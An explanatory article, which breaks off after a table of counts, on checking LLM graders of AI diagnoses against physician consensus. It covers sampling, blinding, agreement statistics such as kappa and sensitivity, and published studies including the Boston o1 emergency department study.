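# Checking automated graders of AI diagnoses against physician consensus

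## What an automated grader does and how physicians check it

An automated grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores another AI system's output, an arrangement many papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". In research on medical diagnosis, the grader compares the diagnosis an AI has written for a patient's case with the diagnosis that counts as correct, and marks the AI's diagnosis right or wrong. Researchers report the share marked right as the AI's accuracy, so a grader that is too lenient or too harsh makes that figure wrong. To check for this, they have physicians grade some of the same diagnoses and report how often the physicians and the grader agree.

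Automated grading is new in healthcare. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found 134 healthcare studies that used an automated grader, of which 7 were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The main appeal of these graders is that they save time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes one project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 short statements about hospital stays, and another in which a physician needed about ten minutes to score a summary that the grader scored in 22 seconds.

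### From a case to an accuracy figure

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of emergency chest-pain cases that began with 9,302 real emergency department visits. The diagnosing system (the AI being evaluated) starts with the triage record and the patient's history, orders tests one at a time, and receives the results that the hospital recorded. When it stops, it submits a primary diagnosis and any secondary ones in free text. The grader (Claude Sonnet 5.5 in this study) compares the submitted diagnoses with the reference diagnosis, the one treated as correct, and scores the list from 1 to 5. The reference diagnosis here comes from the hospital's discharge record. A score of 4 or 5 means that the system named the cause of the chest pain as its primary diagnosis, and accuracy is the share of visits that score 4 or more. Ten models working through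 400 visits each produce 4,000 lists to grade.

A grader is needed because the diagnoses are written as free text. A short multiple-choice list wouldn't work, since the 94 most common diagnoses cover only half of the visits. A simple program could compare the diagnosing system's text with the reference diagnosis. Suppose the reference is "infective endocarditis", an infection of the heart's inner lining, and the system writes "bacterial endocarditis". A physician would normally accept this answer because bacteria cause most of these infections, but exact text matching would mark it wrong. Counting shared words would give it credit, but would also give credit to "nonbacterial thrombotic endocarditis", a condition in which sterile clots form on the heart valves and antibiotics do nothing. Wu and colleagues, using terms for heart attacks and torn arteries, also concluded that word overlap can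 both reject correct diagnoses and accept wrong ones.

Comparing diagnoses as plain text can distort results considerably. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured how often models change their diagnosis during a conversation with a patient. For one model, a plain-text comparison of the names that a medical dictionary could not resolve would have raised the apparent rate of change by 22.2 percentage points on difficult cases and 4.5 points on exam questions, because it would have counted each rewording of a diagnosis as a change.

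A language model can recognize the same diagnosis in different words, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) instructs its grader to accept synonyms and abbreviations, and to accept "pneumonia" where the reference is "community-acquired pneumonia". The grader is told not to give credit for a disease that the answer mentions only to rule it out, and to pass an answer that lists several diagnoses only if it clearly settles on the correct one. Another team could reasonably write stricter or looser rules. Wu and colleagues found that their grader initially scored diagnoses 0.32 points too low on average on the five-point scale. After they adjusted its instructions against a clinician's ratings, the gap was 0.03.

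Automated graders can score the same responses differently even when they follow the same rules. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave three leading models the same responses and the same published scoring rules. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the mean score from physicians was 88%, compared with 80% from GPT-5, 77% from Gemini and 71% from Claude. Claude was the harshest of the three models on those cases but the most lenient on a set of emergency cases. The choice of grader alone can therefore change a score by 17 points, and a grader that does well on one kind of case needs to be checked again on other kinds.

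### A right diagnosis and a right mark

Comparing an automated grader with physicians usually establishes only whether the grader marks diagnoses as physicians would. Readers can easily assume that it also establishes whether the diagnoses are right, which depends on the patient's condition.

A patient with endocarditis might be recorded as having pneumonia because infected fragments had reached the lungs and nobody looked further. If the diagnosing system answers "infective endocarditis", the grader will mark it wrong because it doesn't match the reference diagnosis of pneumonia. Physicians given the same reference and instructions will also mark it wrong, so they will agree perfectly with the grader even though the diagnosis is correct.

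In the real patient visits that Wu and colleagues used, the most frequent discharge diagnosis, at 7.4%, was "chest pain", which is the complaint the patient arrived with and names no cause. A grader and a panel of physicians could agree on every one of those visits without establishing what was wrong with the patients. A study can instead give the physicians the full case and let them overrule the reference diagnosis. The researchers then have to work out whether a disagreement comes from a bad grader or a bad reference. So the first thing to find out about any check is what information the physicians saw.

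### The steps of a check

Researchers first draw a hand-reviewed sample, the subset of graded diagnoses that physicians will also grade. Random sampling gives every diagnosis the same chance of selection, which keeps researchers from picking easy cases and lets percentages in the sample estimate those for the whole set, within sampling error. But a random sample of a good system's output contains few wrong diagnoses, and only those can reveal a false pass, in which the grader accepts a diagnosis that physicians reject.

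A stratified sample takes a set number from each of several groups, such as specialties or diagnosing systems, so that no group is left out by chance. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) took 50 texts for each of six diseases to check a grader that decides whether a text attributes a disease to a patient. If the groups differ in size, an overall figure has to weight each group's result by its share of the full set.

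Researchers can also choose cases by the grader's verdict. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, sampled 200 free-text answers, half that the grader had passed and half that it had failed. The grader agreed with the human annotator on 96.5% of them, although the annotator was one of the study's authors and not a clinician. Sampling this way ensures there are enough failed answers to check whether the grader rejects good answers (a false fail), but it also changes the balance of passes and fails in the sample, which affects the percentages calculated from it.

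Physicians should not see the grader's marks, because a "correct" beside a borderline answer may lead them to go along with it, which inflates agreement. They also should not know where a diagnosis came from, since some physicians distrust AI and others have a favourite product. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of hidden markers in AI-written medical text, a physician annotated 650 outputs without knowing which model had produced each one. Wu and colleagues also blinded the grader, presenting every list of diagnoses as the work of an emergency physician, whether a person or an AI had written it.

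The physicians then grade independently, ideally with the same instructions as the automated grader. If they confer first, they can all end up adopting the view of the most senior or most confident physician. Independent grades also show how much physicians agree with each other, which is the natural standard for judging the grader.

The physicians' marks have to be combined into one verdict, the physician consensus, so that one physician's mistake does not count as the grader's error. Three physicians can vote, or their median can be used if they mark on a numerical scale. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which three experts labelled answers to patients' questions. At least two of them agreed on 95.8% of the answers, but all three agreed on only 66.3%, so a majority label can hide a lot of disagreement. With two physicians, someone has to break ties. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L*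 (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a health benchmark, agreed on 75.6% of the items whose text was the same for both, and adjudication produced the final labels. Physicians can also discuss their differences, which lets one of them point out a detail the others missed but brings back the risk that one person decides the verdict.

Some studies drop the cases on which physicians disagree. This makes the grader look more accurate, because those cases tend to be the hard ones. How a study defines consensus can affect the result as much as the grader does. Li and colleagues cite a study in which one grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time and the majority of experts 51%.

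A second automated grader can't replace these checks. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency diagnoses, another model re-graded the results and counted the same number of matching diagnoses as the original grader in 89.7% of cases. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one model. But two models can share a mistake, which is presumably why the study added a manual review of 100 sampled cases, where the count matched the grader's in 94%.

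### The figures from a 100-case sample

Suppose researchers draw 100 diagnoses at random, and the physicians accept 80 of them by consensus. The grader passes 76 of those 80. It also passes 6 of the 20 that the physicians reject.

| | Physicians accept | Physicians reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 76 | 6 (false passes) | 82 |
| Grader fails | 4 (false fails) | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

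The agreement rate is the share of cases with matching verdicts: (76 + 14) / 100 = 90%. Another 100 cases would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express that uncertainty for a percentage, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of cases, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 100 it runs from about 83% to 94%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 diagnoses came from five systems working on the same 20 patients, the true uncertainty would probably be wider, because a patient whose diagnosis is awkward to grade would turn up five times.

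Some of the agreement would arise even if the grader paid no attention to the diagnoses. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes that part out. Imagine that the grader and the physicians each hand out verdicts at random but keep their own pass rates, 82% and 80%. They would both accept 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6% of cases and both reject 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6%, which makes 69.2% agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the most that was available above chance:

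kappa = (0.900 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Published scales label ranges of kappa with words such as "substantial" or "good", but Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

Sensitivity and specificity separate the two kinds of error, which neither figure above does. Sensitivity is the share of physician-accepted diagnoses that the grader passes, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of physician-rejected diagnoses that the grader fails, here 14 of 20, or 70%, so the grader passes nearly a third of the diagnoses it should fail. The specificity rests on only 20 cases, so its Wilson interval is wide, from about 48% to 85%. Readers can't work out the specificity or its interval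 from a paper that reports only "90% agreement, n = 100".

The same imbalance has appeared elsewhere. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as graders of feedback on students' computer programs and found that they recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Programming is very different from medicine, but the result is a good reason to ask for both rates.

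In the example, the grader passes 82% of answers and the physicians pass 80%. The rates are close because the grader's six false passes and four false fails nearly cancel. The same grader would inflate the accuracy of a weaker diagnosing system by more, because it would have more wrong answers to pass by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity and specificity to correct for this.

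These figures depend on drawing the diagnoses at random. If the researchers had instead taken 50 diagnoses that the grader passed and 50 that it failed, they would expect physicians to accept about 46 of the first 50 (76 of 82, or 93%) and reject about 39 of the other 50 (14 of 18, or 78%). With the same grader, agreement would fall from 90% to 85%, sensitivity would fall from 95% to 81%, and specificity would rise from 70% to 91%. Weighting the two groups back to 82% and 18% of the total recovers the original figures, and a study that samples by the grader's verdict has to do this before it describes the full set.

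Weighted kappa and F1 are also common measures. For graders that give scores on a scale, weighted kappa treats 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the grader's passes that physicians accept (76 of 82 in the example). F1 is 0.94 in the example and at least 0.97 in the single-clinician check in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026).

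### When nearly every answer is correct

As diagnosing systems improve, physicians reject fewer of their diagnoses, and both headline figures become harder to interpret. In the table below, the grader has the same 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity as in the example, and only the share of diagnoses that physicians accept changes.

| Physicians accept | Agreement rate | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Agreement if the grader passed everything |
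|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 0.65 | 50% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 69.2% | 0.68 | 80% |
| 95% | 93.8% | 87.6% | 0.50 | 95% |
| 98% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 0.32 | 98% |

Agreement rises while kappa falls by half because, when the physicians and the grader both accept almost every diagnosis, chance alone produces most of the agreement. A few disagreements then use up much of the little room left for agreement beyond chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes to very common outcomes. Kappa can even be negative, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows. If physicians reject 5 diagnoses out of 100 and the grader fails 5 different ones, they agree on 90 cases, as in the worked example, but kappa is about −0.05.

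Kowalska and colleagues describe a real veterinary case in which two examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Because nearly all the eyes were fit, kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that fit and unfit eyes were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. But the low kappa also reflected real disagreement about unfit eyes. When agreement was calculated separately for each category, it was 94% on fit eyes and only 22% on unfit ones.

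That makes a low kappa ambiguous. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* found its lowest kappas on rare kinds of error and attributed them to rarity, noting that agreement between two automated graders fell on the same items. This is plausible, but a grader that is bad at spotting rare errors would produce much the same pattern. The four counts behind the kappa help distinguish the two explanations if the sample contains enough rare cases.

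The last column of the table is the more worrying one for patients. Once physicians accept 95% of diagnoses, a grader that passes everything beats the real grader on agreement, even though its specificity is zero. Ren (2026) ran into this problem in *MAM-AI* while choosing a grader for a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The test set held 6,853 items on which physicians had marked whether an answer met a written criterion. Always choosing "met" agreed with the physician consensus 85.2% of the time. Of the five candidates, Llama-4 Maverick had the highest agreement, at 88.7%, but also the most false passes, catching only 44.6% of the answers physicians had rejected. GPT-5 had the lowest agreement, at 71.8%, but caught 81.9% of the rejected answers. Ren chose a model with 81.6% agreement, lower than always choosing "met", because it caught 67.9% of the rejected answers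 without rejecting nearly as many good answers as GPT-5.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, where they asked graders to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The graders generally agreed well with the experts, with a median of about 0.84 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. However, the share of harmful errors they caught ranged from 13% to 90%, and the setup that caught the most agreed least with the experts because it also raised many false alarms.

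The error rate here also depends on the denominator. In the privacy study, the human annotator overturned 19 of the grader's 51 verdicts that a patient had a disease. Those 19 errors are 37% of these verdicts, but 6% of the 300 texts in the sample.

A grader that makes no errors in a check may still make errors on other cases. Suppose it matches the physician consensus on all 100 randomly chosen diagnoses. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The grader's true error rate could therefore still be about 3%.

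For false passes, n is the number of diagnoses that physicians rejected. If the grader in the worked example had failed all 20 wrong diagnoses, its false-pass rate could still be as high as about 15%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 wrong diagnoses with no false passes. A random sample needs about 300 cases to include 60 wrong diagnoses when physicians accept 80% of the diagnoses, and about 1,200 when they accept 95%.

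## Physicians as the only graders: the Boston emergency department study

Researchers who have physicians grade every answer don't need to check an automated grader. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) on emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Peter Brodeur, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, called humans the "ultimate baseline" for judging an AI's performance and safety. Two physicians graded the same answers separately before discussing them, so the study also shows how consistent the physicians' grading is.

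*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, describes the method more fully. It covers 79 emergency patients and 948 lists of possible diagnoses. The final paper covers 76 patients, which makes 912 lists, and reports the graders' agreement on 911 of them.

### From patient records to blinded lists

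The researchers drew 80 cases at random from a two-week period and could not retrieve the data for one. The hospital had admitted all the patients to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample leaves out everyone the emergency department sent home.

The researchers took each patient's record at three points. At triage, it contained little more than the main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. After the emergency physician's evaluation, it also contained the history, examination, scans and blood tests. On admission, it included the ward team's notes as well. At each point, o1, the older GPT-4o and the two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The later records included the treating doctors' own assessments, so the models and the two physicians were giving second opinions. Gustavo Carneiro makes a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction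 to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objecting to a press release that described the task as making "emergency room decisions".

Two other attending physicians, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, set the reference diagnoses. Each read a patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and they resolved disagreements in person. They then graded the lists.

To hide who had written each list, the researchers had a language model spell out abbreviations such as "PE" (pulmonary embolism), and then put every answer in the same format. An emergency physician compared 100 reformatted lists with the originals and found one error, where the process had turned a list of diagnoses into a list of follow-up tests. The researchers corrected it by hand. At the same rate, the lists that nobody compared would contain about eight more errors.

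The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI. One answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of lists and the other for 83.6%, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked. It did for most lists, but the second grader correctly identified the source of 15.2% of all lists and was right about 93% of the time when making a guess. Around 140 lists were therefore recognizable to one of the two graders, and a bias for or against AI could have affected those scores.

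### The Bond scale

Kanjee and Rodman scored each list on the Bond scale. It comes from Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, who tested four diagnosis programs on 20 cases, with the best two averaging 3.45 out of 5. Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, set out the version now in common use:

| Score | What the list contains |
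|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close to it |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related that probably would not have helped |
| 0 | Nothing close |

There is no score of 1, although some studies use 1 instead of 0 for the lowest category.

Brodeur and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as a success. This makes sense for a second opinion, since a physician who reads a very close diagnosis can usually find the exact one with further tests. A diagnosis scored 3 is much less useful. Another experiment in the paper shows that the cut-off greatly affects the results. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview, an early version of o1, put the exact diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere in its list in 78%. Counting any diagnosis that was at least potentially helpful raised the figure to 98%.

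The scale also ignores where in the list the correct diagnosis appears. In one of the journal's cases, the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third, and its list still scored 5. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this kind of scoring rewards long lists. That is a fair criticism of the journal cases, where the model could list any number of diagnoses, but in the emergency cases everyone was limited to five. o1's 67.1% at triage is the share of patients for whom its list included an exact or very close diagnosis in any position, not the share for whom it ranked the right diagnosis first, as allenlimd describes it.

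### The results and the graders' disagreements

These are the shares of the 76 patients for whom each list scored 4 or 5, with the number of patients in brackets:

| | Triage | Emergency physician's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51) | 72.4% (55) | 81.6% (62) |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42) | 61.8% (47) | 78.9% (60) |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38) | 52.6% (40) | 69.7% (53) |

The study found statistically significant differences at the first two points. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician.

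Kanjee and Rodman had given the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed them. The paper reports agreement for its other physician-graded tasks too:

| Task | Same score | Kappa | How graders settled differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients: diagnoses | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 | Discussion |
| Journal cases: diagnoses | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 | Discussion |
| Journal cases: next test | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 | Discussion |
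| Teaching cases: written reasoning | 79 of 80 (99%) | 0.89 | Third physician |
| Five treatment cases | – | 0.71 | Third physician |
| Six older diagnostic cases | – | 0.42 | Third physician |

The 54% understates how closely the physicians agreed, because a 4 against a 5 counts as a disagreement even though both are successes. The kappa suggests that many disagreements were this small. If two graders use five scores in the same proportions, they agree at least 20% of the time by chance, so with 54% agreement an ordinary kappa could be at most (0.54 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.43. The reported 0.51 is almost certainly a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and which the preprint specifies for the journal cases. Neither figure shows how often one physician gave a 3 or less and the other a 4 or more, which is the only kind of disagreement that changes the accuracy.

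The same two physicians used the same scale on the journal cases and agreed much more often. One likely reason is that those cases end in a definite diagnosis, whereas an emergency patient may have several problems and a record that doesn't show which one mattered most. Another is that o1-preview's lists included the exact diagnosis in most of the journal cases, so both graders could often give a 5. Agreement on journal cases isn't always high, though. In the study by Chan and colleagues, the two graders gave the same score on 72 of 100 cases.

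Graders often disagree about how specific a diagnosis has to be. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, think this is probably why their results differed from those of an earlier study of the same cases. Only one specialist reviewed each case, so their study can't show how often two would have disagreed.

Grading the diagnoses for 76 patients also took a lot of work. Kanjee and Rodman each scored more than 900 lists and then had to settle 415 differences. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had replaced the model. The sample is also too small to show which kinds of patients the model tends to misdiagnose, since it missed the diagnosis for only 25 at triage. Wei Xing, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that nobody knows whether o1's errors fall mainly on older patients or people who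 don't speak English.

### What reconciliation hides

Reconciliation turns two scores into one. Suppose the reference diagnosis is "fungal endocarditis" and a list has only "endocarditis". One physician gives it a 5 for naming the disease, and the other gives it a 3 because fungal infections need different drugs. They discuss it and agree on a 4. The list now counts as a success, just like one that both physicians initially scored 5. The final label also doesn't show whether the discussion corrected a mistake, such as a missed synonym, or settled a real difference of opinion.

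This matters for the Boston results, but probably not enough to overturn the main one. Because the graders were mostly blind to the source, careless or inconsistent scoring would be more likely to blur the difference between o1 and the physicians than to create one. Such scoring is unlikely to explain o1's nine-patient lead over the better physician at triage, but the two-patient lead at admission could have disappeared if the graders had scored a couple of borderline lists differently. Uncertainty about the labels also adds to the sampling error. The Wilson interval for o1's 51 successes out of 76 at triage runs from about 56% to 77%, even when every label is treated as certain.

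It matters more when researchers use reconciled labels to check an automated grader. If the grader gives the endocarditis list a 3, it is marked wrong even though one of the physicians originally gave the same score. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original scores and reporting the grader's errors separately for lists on which the physicians first agreed and lists on which they didn't. A grader that fails mostly on lists where the physicians disagreed is much less worrying than one that fails where they agreed.

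### Can a grader agree with physicians more than they agree with each other?

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, asked seven resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) to read 360 chats between a patient and a doctor and give three diagnoses for each. Actors or medical experts played the patients, and in half of the chats a language model played the doctor. The researchers then had eight language models diagnose the same chats. They divided each model's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another, so a score above 1 means the model agreed with the physicians more than they agreed among themselves. When agreement meant sharing at least one of the three diagnoses, six of the eight models scored above 1, with DeepSeek-V3 highest at 1.16. Agreement also varied more between different pairs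 of physicians than between a model and different physicians.

An automated matcher decided whether two diagnoses were the same, but its results call for caution. It was right on 98% of test pairs, with precision and sensitivity of about 90%. Those figures imply that only about one pair in nine was a true match, so a matcher that rejected every pair would have been right about 89% of the time. In one published example, it matched pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a chronic bladder condition.

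The study also measured disagreement about what was wrong with the patient. Kanjee and Rodman had already agreed on the diagnosis but disagreed about how close each list came to it. Physicians can differ over the reference diagnosis and then over the grade.

An AI grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, but this doesn't prove that it is better than they are. Suppose three physicians each give the right pass or fail mark 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with any one of them 90% of the time and with their majority verdict 97% of the time. It's therefore reasonable to expect a good grader to exceed 82%.

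But a mediocre grader can beat it too. One that is right only 85% of the time, and so worse than every physician on the panel, would agree with the majority on

0.85 × 0.972 + 0.15 × 0.028 ≈ 83%

of cases. A paper could truthfully report that this grader agrees with the consensus more often than the physicians agree with each other. The comparison is unfair because a majority verdict contains fewer random mistakes than one physician's marks. A fairer test is how often another physician, who had no part in the consensus, agrees with it. In this example that would be about 88%, and the grader falls short. The Boston study can't supply that figure because both graders helped to produce the final score, but expert panels in a South African study re-scored each other's cases, which allows a comparison of this kind.

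### Errors that physicians share

The calculation above assumes that physicians make different mistakes. When they make the same mistake, neither a majority vote nor a larger panel removes it.

Brodeur and colleagues include results from an earlier survey of 553 practitioners, most of them physicians, who estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test. For a breast cancer case, the reference probability after a positive test was 3–9%, but the practitioners' median estimate was 50%. For a urinary tract infection, the reference probability was at most 8.3%, and their median estimate was 80%. The reference values could be disputed, since an expert panel set them based on published research, but panel error is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

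The language models made some of the same mistakes. After a positive test for pneumonia, the reference range was 46–65%, but the practitioners, GPT-4 and o1-preview all had median estimates of about 95%. If researchers had judged the models on that question by their agreement with the practitioners, the models would have looked almost perfect. Grading diagnoses is a different task from estimating probabilities, but models could share physicians' mistakes there too, since they learn from text that physicians wrote.

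Similar training can make shared errors more likely. In *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance with radiologists*, five radiologists diagnosed 150 brain tumour cases from scan reports, and the neuroradiologists agreed with each other more than with the general radiologists. That might reflect greater expertise or shared habits. Kanjee and Rodman are both internal medicine physicians at the same hospital, and they set the reference diagnoses and graded against them. If both misread a record, their agreement figure would not show it. They did have the follow-up visits to go on, though, and a later scan or biopsy can expose a mistake that every physician made at the time.

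## Yes-or-no matching of diagnoses: Google's grader and its successors

The simplest automated grader compares two diagnoses and outputs yes or no. Google researchers built an early one for the study of journal cases by McDuff and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025. The model behind it is long out of date, but other researchers have reused the wording of the grader's prompt. Later checks of similar graders found 82% to 100% agreement with physicians.

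### One question for each diagnosis

McDuff and colleagues had a language model write a ranked list of up to ten possible diagnoses for each of 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They then gave Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, one diagnosis from the list along with the reference diagnosis, and asked whether the prediction was correct. The question was one line long and had no rules about synonyms or how specific a diagnosis had to be. Med-PaLM 2 therefore had to judge, for example, whether "endocarditis" was correct when the reference was "fungal endocarditis".

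The grader answers the question for every diagnosis on the list. Top-n accuracy is the share of cases in which at least one of the first n diagnoses gets a yes. If the first yes comes at the fourth diagnosis, the case counts as correct for top-5 and top-10 accuracy but not for top-1 or top-3.

By this measure, the diagnosing system's top-10 accuracy was 59.1%. Specialists also scored its lists on the Bond scale and gave 54% of them a 5, meaning the list included the actual diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues called the automated and human results broadly comparable, but they didn't report how often the grader and the specialists agreed on a given list.

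Similar totals don't show how often the grader and the specialists agreed on individual lists. The totals differ by 5.1 points, so agreement could be at most 94.9%. It could be as low as 13.1% with the same totals if the grader had passed mainly the lists that specialists scored below 5. No sensible grader would do that badly, but a grader that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time, with errors that nearly cancel, could produce the same totals. Part of the gap may come from lists that specialists scored 4, for a very close diagnosis, since a yes-or-no grader has to count each of those as either a match or a miss.

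Asking about ten diagnoses also gives the grader ten chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect diagnoses and its mistakes are independent, a list of ten incorrect diagnoses will pass 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% of the time. With a 5% error rate, the list will pass 40% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on near misses, so these figures are only a guide. Still, an error rate of about 1.2% per diagnosis would be enough to raise top-10 accuracy from the specialists' 54% to the grader's 59.1%. A grader that is almost always right on single pairs of diagnoses can therefore still noticeably inflate top-10 accuracy.

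### Reusing the question with another model

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, used the same question to score models on 897 cases drawn from published case reports. They described the prompt as already validated, with high agreement with human raters. This overstates the earlier finding, which was only "broadly comparable" and applied to Med-PaLM 2, whereas they ran the prompt on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

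It also had the grader mark ten separate answers from each diagnosing system for every case, instead of one ranked list, and counted a case as correct if any of the ten was marked right. OpenAI's o3 scored 47.0% with one answer and 64.5% with ten. Much of that rise is probably real, since a model that misses the diagnosis on one attempt can reach it on another. But each additional wrong answer is also one more that the grader could pass by mistake, and measuring how much such mistakes contributed would require physicians' marks on the same answers.

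Physicians did check other parts of *MedCaseReasoning*. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each, and found that 92% of the reference diagnoses were faithful to the original article and could reasonably be inferred from the case. A physician also checked a different grader, o4-mini, which checked whether the models' reasoning included the reasons given in the case reports, and agreed with it on 84 of 89 points. The paper reports no such check of gpt-4o-mini's verdicts on the diagnoses, which produce its main accuracy figures. That check would have been the quickest, since comparing 100 pairs of disease names doesn't require reading the cases and would probably take a physician an hour or two.

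An agreement figure applies only to the prompt, grader model, type of case and diagnosing system it was measured with, because each affects which mistakes the grader can make. A new prompt might require the grader to reject "endocarditis" when the reference is "fungal endocarditis", which would change its verdict on every similar answer. Changing the model can matter just as much. Buckley and colleagues found that three graders using the same rules gave average scores up to 17 points apart. The type of case matters because appendicitis has few other names, while a rare genetic syndrome may have several names and subtypes.

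A system's grade can depend on how it words its diagnoses as well as on whether they are correct. *MedCaseReasoning* reports training several models on its own cases, which raised the ten-answer accuracy of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, from 33.2% to 47.9%. The training may have improved the model's diagnoses, but it may also have taught the model to name diseases the way case reports do, which could make its answers easier for the grader to match. Checking the grader on the untrained model's answers wouldn't reveal this effect.

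If any of these things changes, the earlier check still gives some reason for optimism, but physicians need to grade a new sample to measure the grader's accuracy.

### Three checks against physicians

Three other studies did check their graders on this task, with very different amounts of physician work.

*Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (Hirosawa, 2024) used 392 published case reports. GPT-4, Google Bard and Meta's Llama 2 each wrote a list of ten diagnoses for every case, which made 1,176 lists. GPT-4 then marked whether each list contained the reference diagnosis. Two physicians, who didn't know which AI had written a list, graded all 1,176 the same way, and a third settled their disagreements.

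*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,933 cases from Eurorad, a European library of radiology case reports. Llama-3-70B marked a response correct if its top three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis. The researchers compared Llama's marks with radiologists' marks on 140 responses, and three radiologists all rated a separate set of 20.

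*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiagAgent, a model trained to order tests and then commit to a diagnosis. GPT-4o compared the final diagnosis with the reference. To check GPT-4o, the researchers drew 100 random instances for each of four measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Three senior physicians from a panel of 12 judged each instance independently, and the majority verdict became the consensus.

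| | Hirosawa | Kim and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
| Answer graded | List of ten diagnoses | Top three diagnoses | One final diagnosis |
| Answers in the check | 1,176 (all of them) | 140 | 100 |
| Grader matched physicians | 966 (82%) | 123 (88%) | 100 (100%) |
| All physicians agreed | 1,044 of 1,176 | 20 of 20 | 78 of 100 |

The 78 in the last column does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the figures that do.

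### Too harsh or too lenient

Hirosawa is the only one of the three to publish all four counts:

| | Physicians accept | Physicians reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 636 | 21 | 657 |
| GPT-4 fails | 189 | 330 | 519 |
| Total | 825 | 351 | 1,176 |

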